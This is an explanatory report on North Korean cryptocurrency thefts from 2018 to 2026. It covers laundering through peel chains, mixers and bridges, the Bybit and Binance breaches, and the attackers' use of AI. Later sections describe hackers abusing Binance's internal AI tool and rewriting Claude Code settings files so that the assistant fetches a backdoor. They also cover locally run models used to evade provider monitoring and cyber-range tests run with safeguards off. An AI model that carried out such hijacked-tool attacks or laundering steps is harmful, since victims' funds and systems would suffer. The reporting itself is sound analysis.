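
### How the hackers launder stolen coins

After a theft, anyone can see where the coins are, and exchanges can refuse them. The hackers have to turn them into money that a bank or supplier will take, which they do in several stages.

North Korean hackers usually start laundering stolen tokens by swapping them for others. The issuer of a token like USDC can freeze it, so the Ronin hackers quickly exchanged theirs on decentralised exchanges for ether, which, like Bitcoin, has no issuer.

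The thieves also split the money. After one theft in 2018, a government told the UN Panel of Experts, they moved it through at least 5,000 transactions, using each wallet only once. One Free Korea's *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese men for laundering stolen South Korean Bitcoin* (2020) explains one such pattern, the peel chain. A large sum passes through a long series of addresses, and at each one a small amount is sent to an account where it can be sold. A program can run the whole chain, and an exchange that receives one of the small payments may see nothing unusual.

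Mixing breaks the trail more thoroughly. Tornado Cash, the best-known mixer for ether, is a program on Ethereum that accepts deposits in fixed amounts of up to 100 ether. Each depositor gets a secret code and can later prove mathematically that it belongs to one of the deposits, without revealing which, and withdraw the same amount to a new address. Because many deposits and withdrawals are identical, observers cannot easily pair them. The Ronin hackers would have needed more than 1,700 deposits of 100 ether to launder the whole haul. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* puts the amount they laundered this way at $455 million, over about two months. A sum that large was difficult to hide because it made up so much of the pool, and analysts could try to match batches of deposits with batches of withdrawals.

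The hackers also use bridges to move money between blockchains, which investigators call chain-hopping. Each blockchain's records are public, but investigators have to find the matching transfer on the next one, which takes time with every hop. According to Chainalysis, part of the DMM money went through a Bitcoin mixer, then across bridges, and on to an online marketplace belonging to Huione, a Cambodian financial group.

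In the last stage, the hackers convert the stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money, usually through over-the-counter brokers, who buy it directly from the seller, often at a discount. The best-documented brokers are two Chinese nationals, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, whom U.S. prosecutors charged in March 2020. U.S. Treasury officials say the two received about $91 million of the $250 million that the hackers stole in April 2018, and another $9.5 million from a second theft. Tian moved more than $34 million through a bank account newly linked to an exchange account, and turned nearly $1.4 million into iTunes gift cards, which some exchanges accept as payment for Bitcoin.

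In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Laundering Over $100 Million in Cryptocurrency*, prosecutors allege that the hackers used doctored photographs and false documents to pass the exchanges' identity checks, and that they spent some of the laundered money on infrastructure for further attacks on financial companies. No court has tested these allegations.

Laundering costs the hackers part of what they steal. South Korean police found that the Upbit thieves had sold 57 percent of the stolen ether for Bitcoin at 2.5 percent below the market price, on three exchange sites that the police think North Korea had set up. The thieves spread the rest over 51 exchanges abroad.

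### What the sanctions on mixers changed

Shortly after the Ronin theft came to light, more than 170,000 of the 173,600 stolen ether were still in the hackers' wallet, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. The hackers therefore laundered most of the money after the theft was public. The Treasury put their address on its sanctions list, which barred American companies from dealing with it, but the hackers moved the ether to other addresses.

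In May 2022 the Treasury sanctioned the mixer Blender, which it said had processed about $20.5 million of the Ronin money, and in August it sanctioned Tornado Cash. Many law-abiding users left Tornado Cash, which shrank the pool of funds and made it harder to hide stolen money there. But nobody could switch the program off, because it runs on Ethereum without an operator. The hackers shifted to other services. In January 2023 they put over $60 million of the Harmony money through Railgun, another privacy tool, according to the FBI. They also heavily used Sinbad, a Bitcoin mixer that some analysts believe was Blender under a new name. American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized Sinbad's website in November 2023. By March 2024 the hackers had returned to Tornado Cash, where UN experts say they laundered $147.5 million.

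An American appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction the Tornado Cash programs, because nobody owns or controls them, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The sanctions had probably slowed the hackers and made laundering more expensive, but by themselves they recovered little of the stolen money. In September 2022 Chainalysis announced that it had helped investigators seize about $30 million of the Ronin money, around 5 percent of what the hackers took.

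### The UN Panel's count

The UN Panel's widest count came out in early 2024, when the Panel was investigating 58 attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023 that it suspected were North Korean. They were worth about $3 billion in all, according to iTnews Asia's *UN experts investigate 58 cyberattacks by North Korea*. That averages about $52 million an attack, though Ronin alone makes up roughly a sixth of the total. The Panel's experts had no power to seize computers or question hackers, and depended on governments, companies and press reports. North Korea has denied hacking anyone.

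This figure is better than the one the UN Panel of Experts reported in August 2019, when it was investigating at least 35 cases in 17 countries, including attacks on banks. The Panel wrote that some estimates put the money North Korea had acquired as high as $2 billion. Seven months later, the U.S. Treasury described the $2 billion as money North Korea had attempted to steal. The Treasury's description makes more sense, because the hackers kept so little of what they tried to take from banks.

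The count of 58 also leaves out smaller sources of income. The Panel looked into a North Korean military unit that mined cryptocurrency and malware that mined it on other people's computers, earning about $25,000 in one case. It also looked into Marine Chain, a Hong Kong company that planned to sell shares in ships as tokens and closed within six months. The count also excludes the wages that North Korea's IT workers abroad send home.

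In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, and the Panel stopped work at the end of April, a month before the DMM Bitcoin theft. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement that October, without the authority of the Security Council.

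## The Bybit and Binance thefts, 2025 and 2026

### Bybit, February 2025

Nine months after the DMM Bitcoin theft, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, again by going through a supplier. Bybit kept much of its ether in a cold wallet whose transfers needed several executives' signatures. The executives prepared and approved transfers on the website of Safe, which makes software for multi-signature wallets. Early in February 2025 the hackers infected a Safe developer's computer and copied login tokens for the company's servers. About two weeks later they changed some of the website's code.

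The new code acted only on chosen wallets, so Safe's other customers noticed nothing. On 21 February Bybit's executives opened what looked like a routine transfer to the exchange's hot wallet. The website showed them the expected address and amount but sent their signing devices a different instruction, which gave control of the wallet to a program the hackers had written. The devices displayed that instruction as code that is hard to read, and the executives signed it. The hackers emptied the wallet and restored the website's original code about two minutes later. Sygnia and Verichains, two security companies working for Bybit, reconstructed the attack from copies of the code that the signers' browsers had saved.

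The FBI blamed TraderTraitor on 26 February, five days after the theft. Blockchain records offer some independent support, because they show that the thieves combined part of the Bybit money with the proceeds of earlier thefts that analysts had already linked to North Korea. Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025* (2026) puts the loss at $1.46 billion, more than 36 percent of all cryptocurrency stolen that year. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that less than 4 percent of the money had been frozen. According to the news aggregator ThreatCluster, Bybit has since sued North Korea, the Reconnaissance General Bureau and Lazarus in an American court. North Korea is unlikely to answer, but a judgment might help Bybit claim any of the money that American authorities seize.

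### Drift, KelpDAO and Bitget, April to September 2026

In April 2026 thieves took $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO, which issues tokens to people who deposit ether to earn a return. Both are decentralised finance services, which run mostly as programs on a blockchain. In September thieves took more than $350 million from Bitget, a conventional exchange registered in the Seychelles.

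The KelpDAO attribution is the firmest of the three. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI holds TraderTraitor responsible for the KelpDAO theft, as it does for Bybit. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) cites the security firm Cyvers, which saw the thieves move about $175 million into two new wallets and start sending it through several services. The Bybit thieves had also used one of these services, THORChain, which swaps coins between blockchains.

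The evidence on Drift is weaker. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, names Drift and KelpDAO among the victims of groups linked to North Korea. But a program generated that summary from news coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the American tracing company TRM Labs, gives better but indirect support. It attributes $7.4 billion of thefts in 2026 to North Korea. Binance, Bitget and KelpDAO make up about $7 billion of that, and Drift would account for most of the rest, so TRM Labs probably counts Drift as a North Korean theft. That judgement rests on one company's own tracing and carries less weight than an FBI attribution.

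Bitget's security systems detected unauthorised transfers from its hot wallets on the evening of 24 September. *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026) puts the loss at $351.6 million, the largest cryptocurrency theft of the year at that point. Greig puts it at more than $387 million, which probably reflects a later count. The head of Bitget said North Korean hackers were likely responsible, and Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) also stopped short of certainty. A company has some reason to blame a state, since losing to one is less embarrassing than losing to ordinary criminals. TRM Labs later listed Bitget among North Korea's five largest thefts, which is better evidence than the company's statement.

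| Victim | Date | Value when stolen | Basis for blaming North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | FBI; links on the blockchain to earlier thefts |
| Drift | April 2026 | $285 million | Private analysts |
| KelpDAO | April 2026 | Nearly $300 million | FBI |
| Bitget | September 2026 | $351.6 million, later given as $387 million | The company and private analysts |
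| Binance | October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | FBI and US Secret Service; private analysts |

### How the hackers reached Binance's wallets

Four weeks before the end of the autumn 2026 run of thefts, Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was still defending itself successfully. It said it had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts that year, including some that used infected software packages, fake video-meeting programs and sham job interviews. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX who has followed North Korean hackers for years, said Binance was "just getting barraged".

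Binance's account of the theft grew as its investigators learned more. Its *Security Incident Update*, published a few hours after the last stolen coins left, named one engineer's laptop as the suspected point of breach. The next day its chief executive, Richard Teng, said there were further points of breach and that the attackers had used a self-destruct mechanism to erase their tools and traces as they went. On 3 November Binance (2026) described a campaign that had started in June. Its findings are preliminary, and outside security firms are due to review them.

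In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. The engineer searched the web for Homebrew, a free program for installing other software on Macs, and downloaded a copy that the hackers had tampered with. The hackers had put their version in an advertisement, so it appeared above the genuine one in the search results, according to a person familiar with the case cited in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

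Binance's security staff noticed the infection, replaced the engineer's computer and changed all the related passwords and keys, which cut off the hackers' access. But by then the hackers had learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets, and a company cannot easily replace the few people who understand how its wallets work.

In September a supposed project director used a legitimate recruitment site to contact a second Binance engineer, who was looking for a new job and whose profile mentioned working at Binance. Someone posing as a human resources officer held the first interview by live video and shared a social media account filled with personal photographs and videos, presumably to look like a real person. In the next interview the engineer met the "chief executive" of a company that did not exist. The interviewers then asked the engineer to take a coding test, and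 the files for the test contained malware (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

The hackers had already used this method against Redbanc, Sky Mavis and Ginco. It works partly because candidates have good reasons to hide a job application from their employer. An engineer who receives an odd file from a customer can ask the security team about it, but one who receives it while secretly applying for another job is less likely to.

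On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. News accounts of the investigation do not explain how the tool helped them. Companies connect such tools to their code, documents and internal systems, and a tool generally acts for whoever is logged in. Two methods would fit what Binance found. The hackers might have used the tool to reach systems that the engineer could not open directly, or they might have planted files or instructions that the tool later carried to colleagues' machines.

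The sequence of events supports the claim that the AI tool helped the hackers get from one employee's computer to two others. Constantin's article opens with a broader claim, that they used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but they waited nine days after reaching those computers before they touched the wallets. Only a limited number of Binance engineers could reach the wallet systems directly, according to the person who spoke to Reuters, so the hackers needed one of those engineers' computers.

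### The theft of 29 October

On the evening of 29 October the hackers worked from one wallet developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other developer. They ran a script that sent orders to an internal signing service, which authorises transfers from Binance's hot wallets. A customer's withdrawal would normally pass through a series of checks before reaching the service, but the hackers' orders skipped them. The hackers did not need to copy any private keys, and Binance found no evidence that they had. Binance's own system issued valid orders that nobody there had approved, as Bangladesh Bank's had ten years earlier.

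| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five hot wallets send 233.46 million XRP to the hackers |
| Soon after | Wallets on the Solana and Optimism networks send about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP |
| Soon after | An internal alert about large transfers reaches Binance's staff, who start to investigate |
| Soon after | A hot wallet sends 18,270 bitcoins |
| Soon after | The hackers gain partial control of an Ethereum hot wallet, and Binance suspends withdrawals |
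| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, becomes final |
| 00:10, 30 October | Binance cancels the hackers' control of the Ethereum wallet |

The XRP, a cryptocurrency used mostly for payments, has received most of the attention because the thieves took it in four minutes. At late November prices it was worth about $220 million, or 3 to 4 percent of the total, while the bitcoins were worth about $1.2 billion. Most of the rest seems to have been ether and tokens on Ethereum and similar networks. By Binance's account, the alert came before the thieves took the bitcoins, so the company lost more after the alert than before it.

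The transfers went on for nearly four hours, but TRM Labs found that most of the $6.36 billion it traced left wallets on ten blockchains in about 20 minutes. A smaller amount then continued to leave while Binance's staff tried to stop the theft.

That delay came from EIP-7702, a feature added to Ethereum in 2025. Before then, an ordinary Ethereum account could move coins only when its owner signed each transfer. Now the owner can sign a single authorisation that lets a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, act for the account. Developers designed this for convenience, for example to let users approve several steps at once. The authorisation stays in force until the owner signs another one to replace or cancel it.

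The hackers used Binance's signing service to authorise their own smart contract. Ethereum gives each account a counter, called a nonce, that rises with every transaction, and it accepts an authorisation only if the authorisation carries the current number. The hackers submitted 50 signing transactions to manipulate the counter and set up their authorisations. Their contract could then move assets out of the wallet without using the signing service again.

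Suspending withdrawals therefore did not protect this wallet. It stopped Binance's own software from sending money out, but the hackers' contract no longer relied on that software. The contract ran on Ethereum's computers, so it would have kept working even if Binance had shut down all its servers. To stop it, Binance had to sign a new authorisation that cancelled the old one.

Binance could not cancel the authorisation quickly because its hot wallet used multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold part of the key and produce a signature together, so the whole key never exists in one place. This makes a key very hard to steal, but it also meant that no engineer could sign a cancellation by hand. Binance had no ready procedure for getting the computers to sign one, so its staff had to work one out during the attack. They finally pointed the authorisation at the "zero address",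 which belongs to nobody, and this cleared the hackers' contract from the account.

A quicker cancellation would have saved only the later transfers, because so much was stolen in the first 20 minutes. Stricter limits inside the signing service would probably have saved far more, such as a cap on how much it would sign in an hour or a second person's approval for a new recipient. Binance has said it is reviewing the service's rules and the protection of its hot wallets. The loss also raises the question of why Binance kept more than $6 billion in hot wallets, a very large amount for everyday withdrawals even at the biggest exchange.

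Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals for several days and reopened them on 1 November. On 20 November it said it had replaced all the missing assets with its own money and two reserve funds. No other victim of the hackers could have covered such a large loss so easily. Ronin's developer had needed outside investors to repay a tenth as much, and DMM Bitcoin had closed after its own theft.

### Where the money went

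About $2.85 billion of the stolen money, or roughly 45 percent, has been frozen or intercepted, according to Binance. At Bybit the share was less than 4 percent. The difference is mostly because Bybit lost ether, which nobody can freeze, while the Binance thieves also took large amounts of stablecoins, dollar-backed tokens such as USDC that their issuers can block. Tether, the largest issuer, froze stolen tokens on Ethereum 37 minutes after they arrived, and Circle blocked $823 million of its USDC before the hackers could convert it, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The FBI and Secret Service had also asked exchanges and other services to refuse money from a list of the hackers' addresses, though several platforms replied that they had no way to block anyone.

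Freezing stolen money does not return it to its owner. One independent investigator estimated that about $32 million had come back, half a percent of the loss, but even that is doubtful. The security council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, moved those coins from a hacker's address into a protected wallet, where they will stay until the network's members vote to release them. Binance has not said how much it has received. On 18 November it obtained a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi. The order covers about 26,000 addresses and lets Binance serve notice on their unknown owners through the blockchain. Such an order can bind an exchange or an issuer that obeys the court, but it cannot stop a transfer of bitcoin.

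The tracing company Elliptic has published the most detailed figures since early November. It values the theft at $6.43 billion, a little more than Binance does, because the two priced the coins differently.

| Position on 20 November 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Frozen or intercepted | 2.85 |
| In wallets that Elliptic links to the theft, mainly ether and bitcoin | 2.35 |
| The rest | About 1.2 |
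| Total, as Elliptic values it | 6.43 |

Some of the last $1.2 billion probably went to other cryptocurrency traders, and some may reflect falling prices or differences in how the companies count. The hackers hurriedly exchanged huge amounts of tokens for ether, and sellers in a hurry get poor prices. Reuters reported that their frantic trading was a windfall for other traders. The timing suggests that the hackers did not launder the missing money. On 30 October, the day after the theft, when they had hardly begun to hide anything, TRM Labs found that issuers had frozen nearly $2.7 billion and that the thieves held $2.4 billion, which already left a gap of about the same size.

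The 18,270 bitcoins that left Binance directly make up about half of the $2.35 billion. They sat untouched at 19 addresses for at least three weeks. Between 17 and 20 November, the thieves emptied five of the nine largest ether wallets, about 488,000 ether worth $860 million, and sent most of it on to new addresses in batches of 12,000. They exchanged only about $70 million of it for bitcoin.

They then put some of the bitcoin through coinjoins, transactions that combine many people's coins so that observers cannot easily tell whose is whose. Elliptic counted 2,310 bitcoins in coinjoins by 20 November, worth $149 million, and 3,930 in a report three days later. These are almost certainly running totals, and even the larger is only about 4 percent of what the thieves took. *Binance hack* (Reiner, 2026) treats them as separate amounts and dates the larger to early November, which cannot be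 right because 90 percent of the 2,310 went in after 17 November. Nearly all the bitcoin put into coinjoins passed through Kruw, a service that organises them. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, said Kruw's operator refuses to block stolen money.

The thieves had prepared the laundering well before they had the money. In the first days they used about 12,000 wallets and moved funds to a new one every 25 seconds. Robinson thought an ordinary program, not an AI agent, was making the transfers under human supervision. By 20 November they had used more than 27,000 wallets on at least 16 blockchains, but Elliptic had found few signs that anyone had turned the coins into ordinary money.

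Barnhart doubts that North Korea is still moving the stolen coins. He told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen coins to Chinese money launderers almost at once for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers take on the risk of freezes. If that happened here, North Korea may already have been paid, though at a steep discount, since few buyers would pay full price for such closely watched coins. This explanation fits the ether better than the idle bitcoins. Launderers who had bought the bitcoins would want their money back quickly, so the hackers may have kept those coins.

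On the reading least favourable to the thieves, they have lost control of nearly half of what they stole and lost part of the rest in bad trades. They still have $2.35 billion in their wallets, which is more than they took from Bybit, and no issuer can freeze it.

### The FBI's attribution and North Korea's denial

The FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor on the weekend of 31 October, two or three days after the theft. The FBI published addresses that held the stolen coins and said its agents had watched the group convert them mainly into ether.

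On 3 November, North Korea denied involvement in the Binance theft. ABC News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a statement by Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, who called the accusation "a trite provocation" and said Washington blindly links her country to cybercrime whenever a large case occurs. Her statement did not address any of the evidence. North Korea has made similar denials about most earlier attacks, including those in the Park complaint, where the evidence against it is strong.

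President Trump was less definite than the FBI. At a Halloween party in Florida, he told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea", but added that investigators could still conclude that it was. His remark is weak evidence against the attribution, because he gave no reason for the doubt and had said publicly that he wanted to restore diplomacy with Kim Jong Un. But it shows that the American government did not have a single public position when the FBI made its announcement.

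Much of the evidence available to outsiders is circumstantial. Binance's hackers used a false recruiter and a coding test, as TraderTraitor had done against Ginco. Elliptic says the thieves moved the money as the Bybit thieves did, through THORChain into bitcoin and then into coinjoins, often within hours. Another group could have copied either method, since the FBI had described both in public warnings. It is harder to see who else could have copied them so well, kept up a five-month operation and organised laundering on this scale. Elliptic, Chainalysis and TRM Labs all attribute the theft to North Korea, but they are not fully independent of one another, because they rely on much of the same public data and share many clients.

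North Korea is very likely responsible, but the public evidence is weaker than in the case against Park Jin Hyok, in which the FBI set out login records and shared code in a sworn statement. That statement came three and a half years after the Sony attack, while the Binance announcement took a weekend. The FBI may have better evidence from the engineers' computers or the false recruiter's accounts, and a later indictment could make it public.

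### Whether the attack was new

Ari Redbord, who heads policy at TRM Labs, called the Binance theft unprecedented. But Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the only new element was the hijacked tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps did not need AI.

Redbord is right about the amount. The hackers took more than four times as much as they did from Bybit and, by TRM Labs' totals, about as much in one evening as in all their earlier cryptocurrency thefts together. But the size of a theft depends heavily on how much money the victim keeps within reach. The same break-in at a smaller exchange would have required the same skill and brought in a fraction of the sum.

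Segal's description fits the preparation well. North Korean hackers had been tampering with software since AppleJeus in 2018 and conducting fake interviews for just as long. They had stolen employees' credentials to reach Sony's network in 2014. By RAND's estimates, an OC3 operation could deceive employees, and nothing in the accounts of the Binance theft suggests that the hackers used a zero-day. The internal AI tool was a new way to move between machines, but intruders have long looked for trusted systems that connect to many computers, such as the server that installed updates in the DarkSeoul attack.

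Segal leaves out the Ethereum authorisation, which was arguably more inventive than the use of the AI tool. Thieves had used EIP-7702 to empty individuals' wallets since soon after it appeared in 2025. The Binance hackers used it against an exchange's signing service, and it kept working after the company had taken the obvious emergency step. This came closer to technical innovation than the use of a forgotten permission at Ronin, because it required specialised knowledge of both a recent change to Ethereum and Binance's private arrangements. The hackers had only nine days on the developers' machines, though they may have studied the Ethereum change for much longer.

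If the hackers succeeded through new skill, Binance could have done little to prepare, but on Segal's view it could have done a good deal, because it chose what its AI tool could access and how many people's computers could be used to reach the wallets. The evidence favours Segal on this point. Binance had caught the June infection and 57 other attempts, so its staff were alert and its detection often worked. Yet one developer's stolen credentials, on another developer's machine, were enough to set off transfers worth more than $6 billion. Since the theft, Binance has tightened its control of employees' devices, added more automated checks for unusual behaviour and announced a research fund with AI companies.

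## What AI tools add to the hackers' ability, 2024 to 2026

North Korean hackers have used large language models, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, since at least early 2024. AI companies and security firms have caught them using the models to write deceptive messages, produce code and research targets, mostly things they could already do. Until 2026 there was little reason to think the models could also give them skills they lack, such as finding new software flaws, but the newest models can do that kind of work.

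### What AI companies and investigators have seen

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can see what its users ask. For Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft and OpenAI compared OpenAI's accounts with the hackers Microsoft was already tracking. Some accounts belonged to Emerald Sleet, Microsoft's name for the spying group Kimsuky. Its operators used OpenAI's models to find experts on North Korea, draft messages to them and get help with simple scripts. TechNadu's *AI Agents Now Utilized in Cyberattack Infrastructure Management* adds that they researched publicly known software flaws, including one from 2022. They could have gotten most of this help from a search engine and a colleague with good English. OpenAI closed the accounts.

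In July 2025 Kimsuky sent a fake draft of a South Korean military identity card to a defence-related organisation and some journalists and activists, supposedly for them to check. The hackers had made the image with ChatGPT, according to Particle.news' *Kimsuky Used ChatGPT to Forge Military ID in South Korea Phishing*, which summarises work by the South Korean security firm Genians.

The clearest case of AI making up for missing skill involves North Korea's IT workers, not its hackers. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that some of these workers held programming jobs at large American companies although they apparently could not write code or professional English without Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts. But the jobs required routine programming, which is far easier than finding new software flaws.

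Google also monitors its Gemini models, and its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, had asked Gemini where wallet programs keep their data and had used it to write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. A second group, UNC4899, used Gemini to write code and research exploits, though Google did not report a finished exploit. UNC4899 overlaps with TraderTraitor, so this is the closest public link between AI models and the people behind the largest thefts.

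Google also investigated one of UNC1069's break-ins. The hackers used a hijacked Telegram account to draw the victim into a fake Zoom meeting, then persuaded the victim to run commands that supposedly fixed a technical problem. They installed seven kinds of malware. According to the victim, they also showed an AI-generated video on the call.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) describes two groups of North Korean IT workers who use AI to invent identities, deceive employers and keep their jobs for long periods. Microsoft calls AI a "force multiplier" in such work and says people still choose the targets and decide when to act. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft also found that North Korean groups use AI after breaking in to make sense of an unfamiliar network, find passwords and study the security controls. Microsoft had seen only early experiments with AI agents, which plan and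 carry out a series of steps on their own. Hackers found them unreliable, and an agent's mistakes could expose an operation.

The warnings grew stronger during 2026. In May, Google found that hackers tied to China and North Korea showed significant interest in using AI to find flaws and build exploits, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) came out on 29 October, a few hours before the Binance theft began. It describes North Korean groups expanding their use of AI, though some have gone much further than others.

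Each of these companies can watch only its own service, and it catches only the accounts it recognises, which probably belong to the less careful hackers. Microsoft and Google also sell security products, so they have some interest in making the threat sound serious. The individual findings are credible, but they cannot show how much the hackers use AI overall.

### Kimsuky's own models

None of those companies could see a model running on the hackers' own computers, but in August 2026 Genians reported evidence of one. Its researchers had spent months studying servers that Kimsuky used to control infected computers, and they found from the logs that the operators also developed malware and tried out AI tools there.

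The operators had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs that run freely downloadable models on a person's own machine. Genians found key files that Ollama creates when it first starts, so the program had been run. Another file showed that the operators had set up GPT4All to answer questions from a collection of their own documents. Genians thinks Kimsuky could use this to search stolen documents with much less reading. The operators had also collected speech-recognition software, which could transcribe stolen recordings, and code libraries for building AI agents into their own programs.

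The same logs show how much the operators still had to learn. One folder held beginners' tutorials from Korean blogs. Genians found no training data and no sign that the group had tried to train a model, and concluded that its work was at the stage of research and learning. One operator wrote a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus program, translated it with Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. Another query was about how hackers use document exploits to attack people. A member of the bank-robbing unit had tried to buy such an exploit on a public forum more than ten years earlier.

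The evidence that the operators were North Korean is fairly good. They used North Korean spellings and kept them even when they corrected a sentence. The logs listed the computer's manufacturer as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of phones and tablets, although Genians does not treat that as proof.

The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* emphasises that a locally run model escapes the monitoring and filters of companies like OpenAI. That is an advantage, especially for handling stolen documents. But the largest open models need several expensive graphics processors, and Genians did not report what hardware the group had. An ordinary machine can run only small models, which are much weaker. Kimsuky's operators also used ChatGPT, which suggests the local models did not meet all their needs.

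### Turning victims' coding assistants against them

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) reports that hackers used victims' own AI tools to spread malware. It blames MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a suspected North Korean group that Google previously called UNC1069, for several break-ins at cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe.

EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) describes how the suspected North Korean hackers posed as recruiters, invited employees to calls on fake video-meeting services, and gave them a supposed technical fix to run. Google judged that language models had probably written some of the scripts the fix launched. Once inside, the hackers changed the settings that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, reads when a developer starts work on a project, so that it downloaded a backdoor the next time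 a developer used it.

Google called this an evolution in North Korea's use of AI as a weapon, according to *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026). It is new in that coding assistants have only recently become common and developers often give them wide permissions. But the model's intelligence played little part in the second step, because the assistant only followed its settings file. The hackers may have abused Binance's internal AI tool in a similar way.

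In the same report, Google described a separate system on an exposed server. It was configured to examine software changes, look for flaws, write exploits and launch them automatically. It was the first system Google had identified that was set up to do all this without human direction, though Google did not verify that anyone had used it. EconoTimes' account does not connect it with North Korea.

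### Whether AI helped the largest thefts

On 2 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that security experts thought North Korean hackers had probably used AI in their recent thefts, including the one at Binance. According to Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, the experts reasoned that the attacks had become more complex and precise, and that a model could have helped the hackers research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. Nobody has confirmed that the hackers used AI, as the article makes clear, but its headline presents the experts' opinion as fact.

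The hackers' greater precision is weak evidence that they used AI, because practice also improves precision. They were spending months inside banks' networks and holding fake job interviews years before ChatGPT existed. The researchers Constantin cites also mention face-to-face meetings with targets, which required people. The experts spoke the day before Binance published its findings, in which the only AI tool the hackers are known to have used was Binance's.

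Still, it would be surprising if nobody used an AI model at any point in a five-month operation. In ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, assumes that every hacking group now uses AI in some way and has benefited from it. But that does not mean the hackers needed AI to rob Binance.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The best evidence of what a model could add to the hackers' ability comes from tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. The institute runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre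 (NCSC), the hardest of which is called Zero Energy.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, one of its hacking exercises, as a company network whose builders had considered the likely attacks and had the design reviewed for security. Most hacking exercises contain a hidden route planted by their designers, so whoever attempts one knows that a solution exists. Zero Energy has no planted route, so to get through, a model had to find weaknesses that the builders had missed.

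The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Both Astra models did original security research during their runs.

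GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). RAND's $10,000 budget for an OC2 operation would pay for about 60 runs at the median cost.

The conditions were easier than those of a real attack.

| Condition in the test | Difference from a real attack |
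|---|---|
| The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off | OpenAI's public models refuse many such requests, and the company monitors accounts |
| No security staff were defending the network | A company may notice an intruder and cut off access |
| A setup error gave the models extra starting access | An intruder normally has to gain that access first |

For these hackers, the head start matters less than the other two conditions, because they are already good at getting a first foothold and a model could take over from there. The range had no defenders, so a model could solve it even if its activity was easy to detect, and nothing in the test rewarded staying hidden. Stealing a guarded file from an alert company would depend on staying hidden.

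Another test also showed a large gain with clear limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, or 38 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The AI Security Institute considers that its own result supports the rating for both Astra models.

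### How much skill a model could supply

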